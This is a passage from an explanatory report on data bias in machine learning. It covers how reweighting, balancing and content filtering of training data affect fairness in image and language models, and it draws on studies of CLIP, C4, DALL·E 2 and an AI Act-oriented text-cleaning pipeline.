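Joint balancing targets the association. It gives each record the weight

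weight = P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

Here Y is the label (hired or rejected), Z is the group (man or woman), and P(Y, Z) is the share of all records with a given label and group. The numerator is what that share would be if hiring were unrelated to sex. The employer hired 90 of the 200 applicants, so P(hired) is 0.45. P(man) and P(woman) are both 0.5.

| | Records | Calculation | Weight | Weighted total |
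|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 60 | 0.45 × 0.5 / 0.30 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Men rejected | 40 | 0.55 × 0.5 / 0.20 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Women hired | 30 | 0.45 × 0.5 / 0.15 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Women rejected | 70 | 0.55 × 0.5 / 0.35 | 0.786 | 55 |

Both groups now have a hiring rate of 45%, the rate for the whole file.

The weights do not correct incorrect labels. If an assessor wrongly rejected a good candidate, the model still learns from the candidate's record that people like her are unsuitable, but the record has a weight of 0.786 instead of 1.

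The weights can also leave the model's decisions exactly as they were. Suppose the model sees only whether an applicant has a gap in their career, and the same 200 records break down like this:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Share hired, unweighted | Share hired, jointly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken career | 52 of 84 | 20 of 34 | 61% | 56% |
| Career gap | 8 of 16 | 10 of 66 | 22% | 28% |

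An employer that interviews everyone with an estimated chance above 50% will interview 84 men and 34 women whether or not the developer balanced the data. Joint balancing removed the link between sex and hiring, but career gaps still predict rejection, and more women than men have them.

### Four causal structures

Schrouff and colleagues worked out when joint balancing succeeds. They divide a model's input into features related only to the label, features related only to the group, and features related to both. A model that doesn't use the group should rely only on the first kind. Whether balancing produces such a model depends on the causal relationships among the label, the group, and the features.

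They tested four tasks in which an artificial marking stood in for the social group, so they knew the true causes:

- **Plain digits.** The model decides whether a handwritten digit is smaller or larger than 5. The digit determines the pen strokes, and the marking is a patch of red or blue noise at the top of the image. In the skewed data, 95% of the images with one colour had the same answer.
- **Reviews.** The model reads an Amazon review and predicts whether readers rated it helpful. Here the causation runs the other way, from the text to the label. The marking is a string added to common words, such as "thexxxx" or "theyyyy".
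- **Digits with a cross.** A green cross in the top left or top right corner is correlated with both the noise colour and the digit. The researchers balanced the colour but not the cross.
- **Digits with mixed colour.** The noise colour depends on the digit and the group together, so the model cannot separate the two by looking at different parts of the image.

The researchers tested each model on data with the same skew or balance as its training data, and on neutral data where the marking was unrelated to the label. The last column gives the equalized-odds gap between examples with different markings.

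| Task and training data | Accuracy, same mix as training | Accuracy, neutral data | Accuracy for worst group, neutral data | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits, skewed | 94% | 72% | 38% | 0.539 |
| Plain digits, jointly balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% | 0.018 |
| Reviews, only the labels balanced | 66% | 56% | 9% | 0.542 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57% | 58% | 40% | 0.060 |
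| Digits with a cross, jointly balanced | 77% | 65% | 56% | 0.094 |
| Digits with mixed colour, jointly balanced | 90% | 67% | 0% | 0.554 |

For plain digits, balancing removed nearly all of the disparity and changed what the network stored. Before balancing, the researchers could recover the noise colour from the network's internal features almost every time, but afterwards they did no better than guessing.

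For reviews, balancing closed most of the gap, but accuracy fell from 66% to 57%. Part of that drop came from losing a shortcut, since the balanced model did slightly better than the unbalanced one on neutral data. But some of the drop was a real loss. Models trained with a penalty that pushes their outputs to be independent of the marking were more accurate on the original data than on the balanced data. In the original reviews, the useful wording was unrelated to the marking. Balancing creates a link between them because it gives extra weight to rare combinations, such as unhelpful reviews with the marking usually found on helpful ones, and therefore to the wording of those reviews.

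The green cross caused a milder failure. The equalized-odds gap was small, but accuracy fell by 12 points once the cross no longer predicted the answer. With mixed colour, the balanced model got every example in its worst group wrong, and its gap was as large as that of the plain-digit model trained on skewed data. The table has no unbalanced model for either task, so balancing may still have helped a little.

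### Why counts cannot tell the cases apart

After joint balancing, group and label are independent in all four datasets. An auditor who checks only the group and label counts would approve all four, including the dataset whose model fails for an entire group.

Schrouff and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for balancing to work. First, among examples from the same group, the features related to the group must carry no information about the label or about the features the model should use. Second, among examples with the same label, the features the model should use must not depend on the group. Both conditions concern features of a photograph or CV that nobody has recorded as data, such as a cross in the corner of the photograph or the tone of a reference.

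An auditor would therefore need to know how the labels were produced. A disease produces the shadows on a chest X-ray, much as a digit produces pen strokes, so X-rays may be a favourable case. Judging applications resembles the review task because an assessor reads the application before making a decision. In this comparison, career gaps correspond to the green cross.

Developers who can train models can investigate in other ways, as Schrouff and colleagues did with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In their sample, about half of the women but only 7% of the men had blond hair. They trained a network to detect blond hair, and joint balancing raised its accuracy for the worst group from 31% to 67%. It also cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.243 to 0.125, a large improvement but far short of the result for plain digits.

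To find out why, they first started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, in case the model's internal features were too crude, but the gap barely changed. They then trained on the original data with a penalty for treating men and women with the same hair colour differently. That reduced the gap to 0.001, but accuracy for the worst group fell to 15%. They concluded that some other, unbalanced factor was probably involved. The result also shows that a model can satisfy equalized odds almost perfectly by being equally bad at recognising a hair colour in men and women.

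Choosing a remedy based on the wrong diagnosis can do harm. When the researchers combined the same penalty with balanced data, accuracy for the worst group improved markedly in the mixed-colour task but fell to chance in the task with the green cross.

### Objects and actions in photographs

The best-known failure of balancing in real photographs fits the pattern of the green cross. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used photographs from COCO, which are labelled with the objects in them, and from imSitu, which are labelled with actions such as cooking. They removed pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

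They then measured leakage, which is how easily somebody could work out a person's gender without seeing the picture. To measure dataset leakage, they trained a second network to guess the gender from the correct labels. To measure model leakage, they trained another to guess it from the model's outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because a model makes mistakes, they compared its leakage with that of correct labels to which they had added random errors, until the labels were as inaccurate as the model:

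amplification = model leakage − leakage of equally inaccurate labels

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in percentage points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Mean average precision (accuracy) | 58.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 34.6 |

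Balancing made the labels nearly useless for predicting gender, but gender could still be predicted from the models' outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled things in the pictures. For example, pictures of cooking might show men and women equally often and still include many children. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, a model that links children with cooking will predict cooking too often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so a developer cannot balance the rest.

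The researchers conclude that naive balancing does not prevent amplification. This fits the imSitu results, where model leakage hardly changed. In COCO, however, it fell from about 20 points above chance to 13, a real but partial improvement. The measure may also overstate the problem, because the second network was given the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and scores contain more information to guess from.

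Changing the training method worked better. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to detect gender from the model's internal features, and the model is penalized whenever the second network succeeds. This cut amplification in COCO from 9.9 points to 4.6 on the original, unbalanced pictures, and precision fell by only about two points. Combining adversarial training with balanced data reduced amplification to 2.5 points, but precision dropped to 43.7, largely because balancing left so few pictures.

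### The case for simple balancing

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven training methods on four standard tests and found that balancing was competitive with more complicated methods. In their simplest form of joint balancing, they randomly discarded examples until every combination of label and attribute had as few examples as the smallest one. The main alternative was group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which repeatedly shifts weight during training towards the group with the most errors. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group where it performed worst.

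| Test | Ordinary training | Equal-sized groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond hair, by gender | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds: type of bird, by background | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI: contradiction between sentences, by use of words like "never" | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, by mention of a social group | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

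Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Training on equal-sized groups also took about a seventh of the computing time. In Waterbirds, the smallest group had 56 pictures, so the balanced set contained 224 of the original 4,795. A model trained on this set still did better on the worst group than one trained on the full set. Idrissi and colleagues use such results to question the usual advice to collect more data.

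All seven methods depended on group labels in the validation data, which the researchers used to choose the best version of each model. Without those labels, results fell by 10 percentage points for training on equal-sized groups and by 13 to 24 for the other methods. Group labels mattered less during training. This supports Ceccon and colleagues' advice to reserve scarce, well-labelled records for testing.

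These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Balancing can raise accuracy for the worst-served group while leaving plenty of information about gender in a model's outputs. How balancing compares with other remedies also depends on the measure. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested their own balancing method on the Adult income records, aiming for demographic parity. Balancing halved the gap between men and women from 18.6 to 9.1 points and raised the error rate from 14.5% to 15.6%. A fairness constraint during training cut the gap to 1.0, with an error rate of 16.4%. Adjusting the finished model's decisions cut the gap to about the same level, with error rates of 17% to 20%. A legislator who wanted demographic parity would get much closer to it with these two methods than with a rule about the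 data.

### Balancing CLIP's training data

Girrbach and colleagues found correlations between LAION-400M and the models trained on it, but these could not show what a corrected dataset would do. To test this directly, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, with and without balancing the data. They trained most of them on a billion pairs of pictures and captions from WebLI, a private Google collection.

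Their balancing algorithm, M4 (Multi-Modal Moment Matching), treats representation bias and association bias as separate targets. Let s be 1 if a picture belongs to a group and 0 if not, let π be the share that the developer wants the group to have, and let y be 1 if the picture shows a given occupation. M4 looks for weights q, averaged over the whole dataset, such that

|average of q × (s − π)| ≤ ε₁, for every group

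|average of q × (s − π) × y| ≤ ε₂, for every group and occupation

The developer chooses small values for the limits ε₁ and ε₂. Meeting the condition on groups brings each group to its target share, and meeting both conditions also removes the association. In the hiring file, the group is men, the target is 0.5 and the occupation is "hired". The average for groups is already zero. The average for hiring is (60 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.075, and the joint-balancing weights bring it to zero.

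M4 handles overlapping groups, such as gender and age, and keeps the weights as close to equal as possible. When it cannot meet every condition, it allows small violations. The researchers used each example's weight as its probability of being kept, which left about 90% of the examples.

They used software to label gender and occupation, with an image classifier for the pictures and a keyword search for the captions. They balanced the two sets of labels separately because merging them can hide a skew that remains in the pictures CLIP's image half learns from and the captions its text half learns from.

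### The effect of adding proxies

As the career-gap example shows, a model can learn a skew through something the developer did not balance. CLIP might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears mostly with men in other images. The researchers therefore made a second balanced version of the data, in which gender was also independent of 42 objects that might connect it to occupations. A language model generated the list, which includes briefcases, tools, helmets, sewing and cars.

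To measure representation bias, the researchers showed each model 8,000 pictures from ImageNet and compared how strongly it matched them to "man" and to "woman". A model should match a picture equally to both words when the picture contains no evidence of gender. Balancing the data reduced the difference, and adding the proxies often reduced it further, especially in models that had larger internal representations and were trained on more data. Training on more data without balancing it did not help.

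The researchers measured association bias, which is how much more strongly each model linked an occupation with one gender than with the other, on three collections of photographs of people. Longer training on unbalanced data increased this bias. Balancing the data reduced it, but adding the proxies gave a worse result than balancing gender and occupation alone.

The researchers think that the extra conditions competed with the original ones, so M4 met the conditions on occupations less closely. Their causal analysis also suggests that balancing proxies is sure to help only if the list of proxies is complete, and that an incomplete list can even strengthen the link the developer wants to remove. No developer can list everything related to gender in a billion web pictures.

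### What balanced fine-tuning unlearned

A company that licenses a model can usually balance only the data it adds at the end of training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested how much that achieves by splitting training into two stages, one with balanced data and one with the original data, and varying their order and length.

Representation bias depended mostly on the data used at the end of training. If the final 10% of training used balanced data, the model largely lost its bias toward one gender. Similarly, a short final stage on ordinary data undid much of the benefit of balanced pretraining.

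Association bias changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. Using balanced data for the last ten per cent of training therefore removed only a little of the link between gender and occupation. The researchers recommend balancing the data from the start, but a company that licenses a finished model cannot do this.

The researchers also trained SigLIP, an improved relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples from a part of WebLI that they had filtered for quality. They gave each model one photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation, such as nurse. The table shows the largest difference across occupations between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

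| Photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A difference of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so 65% of the time on FairFace. The improvement might have been larger if this version of the data had left out the proxies, which had weakened balancing's effect on associations in CLIP. The researchers conclude that balancing is useful but "insufficient for obtaining fair downstream behavior".

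### Classification and retrieval

Balancing CLIP's data improved its ability to classify pictures but weakened retrieval, which is matching a picture to its caption or a caption to its picture. Both effects were statistically significant. They arose mainly because M4 had dropped many pictures of people to break the link between gender and occupation, and had little to do with fairness itself. The number of pictures labelled "adult" fell by about a quarter. ImageNet, a standard test of classification, has few pictures of people, so the models had more relevant examples to learn from. The loss hurt retrieval because about 40% of the pictures in COCO, the standard test used for it, have captions that mention people.

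The researchers confirmed this by removing pictures of people at random, without balancing, which produced the same gains and losses. Keeping the pictures and replacing words such as "female" with "person" in the captions greatly reduced the side effects.

With SigLIP and the filtered data, the trade-off disappeared. The balanced model classified 77.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 77.0% for the unbalanced one. In COCO, the balanced model ranked the right caption among its top five choices 87.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the unbalanced one. The balanced CLIP models could still tell men from women as well as the unbalanced ones, so they had not become less biased by losing the ability to recognise gender. Balancing therefore need not make a model worse, but a provider has to test the model on pictures of people as well as objects to know whether it has.

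### Larger models and newer tests

Even at a much larger scale, collecting more data was not a substitute for balancing it. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, using the same amount of computation for each. The largest dataset narrowed the differences in accuracy between household income groups and between world regions, but had no effect on representation bias or on the association between gender and occupation.

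In the same study, the researchers also raised seven languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, to 1% each of the training data. Each had made up between 0.001% and 0.267% of the original data. The model improved on those languages and on tests of cultural diversity, with little loss elsewhere. In the X-ray experiments, too, more examples of an underrepresented group improved the model's performance on that group.

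In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) applied the filters from *CLIP the Bias* to WebLI's 10 billion pictures to train a public family of Google models, and they report improved fairness. They also changed the training objectives and the mix of languages, so the improvement cannot be credited to balancing alone.

There is less evidence on large language models. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) presents resampling and reweighting as ways to improve both fairness and robustness, but results from direct tests are less consistent. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) reports an experiment on data meant to make chat models less biased, which contained far more examples of some kinds of stereotype than of others. Balancing the number of examples of each kind gave better results in 62.5% of the comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

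In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, to recommend films. Their data came from 3,620 men and 1,375 women who had rated films online. The original version contained 20 training examples per person. The gender-balanced version had the same total number of examples, but half came from women. They then checked how often the model's ten recommendations included the next film that a person had liked.

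Balancing lowered this hit rate from 12.47% to 11.32% and widened the gap between men and women from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. The wider gap is weak evidence of harm because the test included so few women that the standard error of the gap is about one point, and the researchers trained each version only once. Balancing by age, in contrast, narrowed some gaps and left accuracy nearly unchanged.

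The way they balanced the data may explain the lower hit rate. They took an average of 36 examples from each woman's viewing history and 14 from each man's without adding any women, so the model saw the same women more often and learned less about the men. The two age groups were closer in size, and balancing changed the number of examples per person much less, to about 23 for older users and 18 for younger ones.

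## Filtering out harmful content and who is removed with it

Filtering deletes examples instead of changing how much they count, as rebalancing does. It is the most common correction after an audit finds harmful content in a dataset. Developers usually filter out toxic language, sexual content or low-quality material, more for safety or accuracy than for fairness. But these filters often delete some groups' words and pictures at higher rates than others', so they can add a skew that the original data lacked.

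### DALL·E 2's filters for sex and violence

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had tried to remove graphic violence and sexual content from the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. For each category, its staff collected a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep, trained a classifier on them, and improved it by labelling pictures it was likely to get wrong. They set the classifiers to catch nearly all the harmful pictures, even if that meant losing many harmless ones, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break the company's content policy.

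To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. The filtered model produced less explicit content when asked for it, but it also sometimes drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men, though OpenAI gave no percentages.

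OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women than of men. The classifiers may also have wrongly flagged more images of women. After filtering, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in captions and "man" 6% less frequent, which supported the idea that the filters affected women more.

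Those counts would not have led anyone to expect the result for chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 48% of their combined total afterwards. The filters may have removed many more women from the set of business pictures in particular, or the model may have exaggerated a small change. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

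### Reweighting the remaining pictures

OpenAI then gave the remaining pictures different weights so that the filtered dataset would resemble the original. In its example, the original dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance.

To do this without listing categories by hand, the company trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each picture's weight was

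weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data therefore got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The company kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture the filter had made rarer.

Reweighting brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions to within about 1% of their original values, undoing most of the shift. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights and reported that its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's for the prompts that had shown the problem. OpenAI did not report how many women appeared in the new pictures.

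The method aims only to reverse the filter's effect, so it does not address the unfiltered model's existing tendency to draw mostly men as chief executives. It gives the remaining pictures of women more weight but cannot restore the deleted ones, and those that remain may show less variety.

OpenAI later also changed the system around the model. When a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, DALL·E 2 applied a new technique to make the results more diverse. The company reported that users were then 12 times as likely to say its pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

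For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this was partly because the broad filters had made generated images less likely to show women. An early version of DALL·E 3 tended to show people who were white, young and female, though nobody has shown that the looser filters caused this. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider range of people.

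### The list of banned words behind C4

C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a collection of English web pages used to train many language models. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words originally meant for filtering search suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. On average, the deleted pages were more than three times as long as the others, probably because a longer page has more chances to include a listed word.

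The researchers grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of these pages were therefore offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

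Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate the dialect of each page:

| Dialect of English | Share of pages deleted | Share of the final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Despite the unequal deletion rates, the list is not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. The figures imply that the dialect would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without the list. The software that classified dialect was trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged longer web pages.

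*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits C4's list and three other filters, including the toxicity classifier used for Dolma. It examines 72,659 web sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. C4's list flagged 77% of the sentences in this set that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures for women and men were 61% and 47%. The set leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages are not the share of all text about each group that the list would remove. A different list, of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

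Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for the same study and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so that figure may not hold for flagged text in general.

### Who passes a quality filter

Filters that aren't aimed at offensive content can also remove some groups of people more than others. DataComp, a public benchmark for building image–text datasets, includes a widely used filter that uses CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption and keeps the best-matching 30%. LAION's makers used a similar filter. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied DataComp's version to 12.8 million image–text pairs and compared the data before and after.

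Software labelled the gender of the person in about 11,000 single-face pictures. Women's share fell from 41% to 38% after filtering. The filter removed pictures of older women more often than pictures of older men, but kept pictures of girls more often than pictures of boys. It also discarded captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" at higher rates. It kept 48% of English captions. By race, pictures labelled Black passed the filter most often and pictures labelled Asian least often.

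Hong and colleagues did not train models on the two versions, so they could not show how these changes affect model outputs. Ghate and colleagues found more bias in models trained on quality-filtered data, although some of their tests were not about people.

For text, *SLAyiNG* (2025) examined why a model trained on Dolma predicted some queer slang poorly. The model's performance on a term correlated with the score from Dolma's quality filter, but not with the score from its toxicity filter. This doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests that an auditor who checks only the toxicity filter could miss the one that matters. In retraining experiments, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering for quality made a language model produce more toxic text.

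### Biased labels in toxicity classifiers

A classifier can use context, which a word list cannot, but it learns from people's judgements. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues of models trained on common hate-speech datasets. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem was label bias. When a developer filters training data with such a classifier, label bias in the data used to train the classifier leads to representation bias in the filtered data.

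A classifier can also learn to treat identity words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of abuse in themselves. Much online abuse targets minorities, so these words appear often in toxic examples.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) compared the consequences of four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, and the other three steered or selected its outputs. All four relied on the same collection of comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

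The researchers measured the models' perplexity on non-toxic tweets (higher perplexity means worse prediction). One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of tweets with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity but also made the model more likely to change the subject, especially after a tweet in African American English. Most of these methods do not change the training data, so the study is better evidence about biased toxicity labels than about filtering a pretraining corpus.

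### What filtering achieved in a larger model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested pretraining filters. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, which had already been filtered with the word list, and on three versions of C4 that they filtered further. For this they used Perspective API, a public tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. They then generated 25 continuations of each web sentence with each model and recorded how often Perspective API rated at least one as toxic. They also measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on other C4 text.

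| Documents kept | Toxic continuation of a toxic prompt | Toxic continuation of a non-toxic prompt | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The best evidence for filtering is that removing 15% of the documents cut toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts by more than a third, with little loss of ability on ordinary text. Human raters also judged the filtered models less toxic. The strictest filter reduced ability much more, leaving the model about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

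Filtering also worsened predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened those predictions most. It also worsened predictions of tweets in African American English more than those in White-aligned English.

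The strictest filter made the model fairer to speakers of the two dialects by one measure but not by others. Before filtering, Perspective API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of tweet prompts in African American English and 59% of those in White-aligned English. Filtering lowered these rates to 22% and 14%. The gap shrank from 13 percentage points to 8, but the ratio between the rates rose from 1.2 to 1.6. Human raters, who judged 100 continuations for each model and dialect, found no clear difference between the dialects before or after filtering.

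The human ratings matter because the tool that scored the outputs was also used to select the training data. People judged most of the continuations that strongly detoxified models produced and the tool scored as very toxic to be harmless. Of the continuations from the most strictly detoxified model that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering until no outputs scored that high might mainly teach the model not to mention gay people.

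Some evidence also suggests that removing toxic text reduces stereotypes. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes an experiment with a small language model trained on about 100 million words. Roughly 3% of the training sentences were toxic or hateful, and deleting them significantly lowered the model's preference for stereotyped sentences while slightly reducing its language ability. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced ability about as much but did not lower stereotype scores as much, so having less data does not fully explain the benefit. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little. These results all come from short sentence tests, which are a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use.

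### A model that learned from 4chan

Developers usually train a language model further before release, so the least toxic pretrained model may not lead to the least toxic assistant. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and the researchers trained each version twice.

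Their explanation is that a network has to store more concepts than it has separate dimensions, so rare concepts overlap with others. If a model has seen little toxic text, suppressing its representation of toxicity may also damage unrelated abilities. More toxic examples should make the representation more distinct and easier to suppress. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained on 25% 4chan data than from those of the model trained only on C4.

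The table compares the C4 model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data, which was about the best proportion. It shows their average toxicity on two sets of prompts, again scored by Perspective API, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes.

| Later treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
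|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the one that had not. After every treatment it was the less toxic of the two, though training on example answers made only a small difference. The result for preference pairs is the most useful in practice, because the two models were then almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity but made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting such text.

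These models were small and learned from 20 to 26 billion tokens, whereas current models learn from trillions. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the right proportion of toxic text by experiment. They measured overall toxicity rather than differences between groups, so their results don't show that keeping toxic text would make a model fairer. Keeping it is also risky, because anyone who uses the pretrained model without further treatment gets the more toxic version.

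### Filters and the duty to correct bias

Under Article 10 of the AI Act, a provider could argue, perhaps correctly, that a toxicity filter is an "appropriate measure" against bias. The experiments with C4 show that the same filter can reduce abuse and make a model worse at handling text by and about the people whom the abuse targets. Görge and colleagues' pipeline, which filters stereotypes from text, needs checking for similar side effects.

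Checking the finished dataset is not enough, because the deleted records are no longer there to count. A provider would have to keep them, or at least record how many it deleted for each group, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. Even then, only testing the outputs can show how much they will change, because this can't be worked out from deletion rates, as GLIDE's pictures of chief executives showed.

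Developers can run such a test without training the full model twice. OpenAI compared two copies of an earlier model, and other developers could use smaller models. The test should measure both toxicity and performance on text by and about different groups. People should judge some of the outputs, since an automated scorer may make the same mistakes as the filter.

A company that licenses a language model usually cannot run this comparison, because the supplier has already filtered the training data. It can still test its own product, for example by checking whether a recruitment tool ranks an application differently when the applicant mentions volunteering for an LGBTQ+ charity.

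## A text-cleaning pipeline tested on Llama and Qwen

Developers can also rewrite biased text instead of deleting it. Counterfactual data augmentation swaps the words that name a group, so a sentence about a male software developer also appears about a female one. Görge and colleagues, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, Huawei and partner institutions, included these swaps in a text-cleaning pipeline. They designed it with the AI Act's duty to find and correct data bias in mind. They then fine-tuned language models on the cleaned text and measured the models' bias. Of the experiments on language models, theirs comes closest to testing what happens when a developer carries out such a duty.

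### From word lists to swapped sentences

The pipeline starts with lists of words that name each group. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, suggested more than a thousand words for each gender, and a person removed those that were rare, ambiguous, outdated, or associated with a group without naming it. That left 142 pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt". Age was harder because few words clearly mean a middle-aged person ("parent", for example, can refer to almost any adult). The final list for middle age had only 19 words.

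The second step counts these words and calculates a demographic representation score. For M groups, the score is

½ × Σ |share of group i − 1/M|, summed over all groups

If a text has seven male words and three female ones, its score is ½ × (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2. An even split scores 0. The highest possible score is 0.5 for two groups and 0.8 for five, so gender and religion scores are not directly comparable. The score is based only on word totals, so it does not detect association bias.

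The third step removes stereotypes. A small language model answers a series of questions about each sentence that names a group, such as whether the sentence expresses a belief about the group or a fact. A larger model then checks the wording of the suspect sentences, such as whether each is about one person or a whole group, and whether it describes a lasting trait or a single event. A regression turns the answers into a stereotype strength score between 0 and 1, and the pipeline deletes sentences that score above about 0.63. For gender, it deleted 13,452 of roughly 510,000 sentences.

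On 134 hand-labelled sentences of real text, this filter was right 80% of the time. But 103 of the sentences contained no stereotype, so a filter that never found one would have been right 77% of the time. Some of the tested filter's mistakes resemble those of toxicity filters. For example, it gave a stereotype strength of 0.72 to a sentence that merely described a man as a Muslim Somali immigrant.

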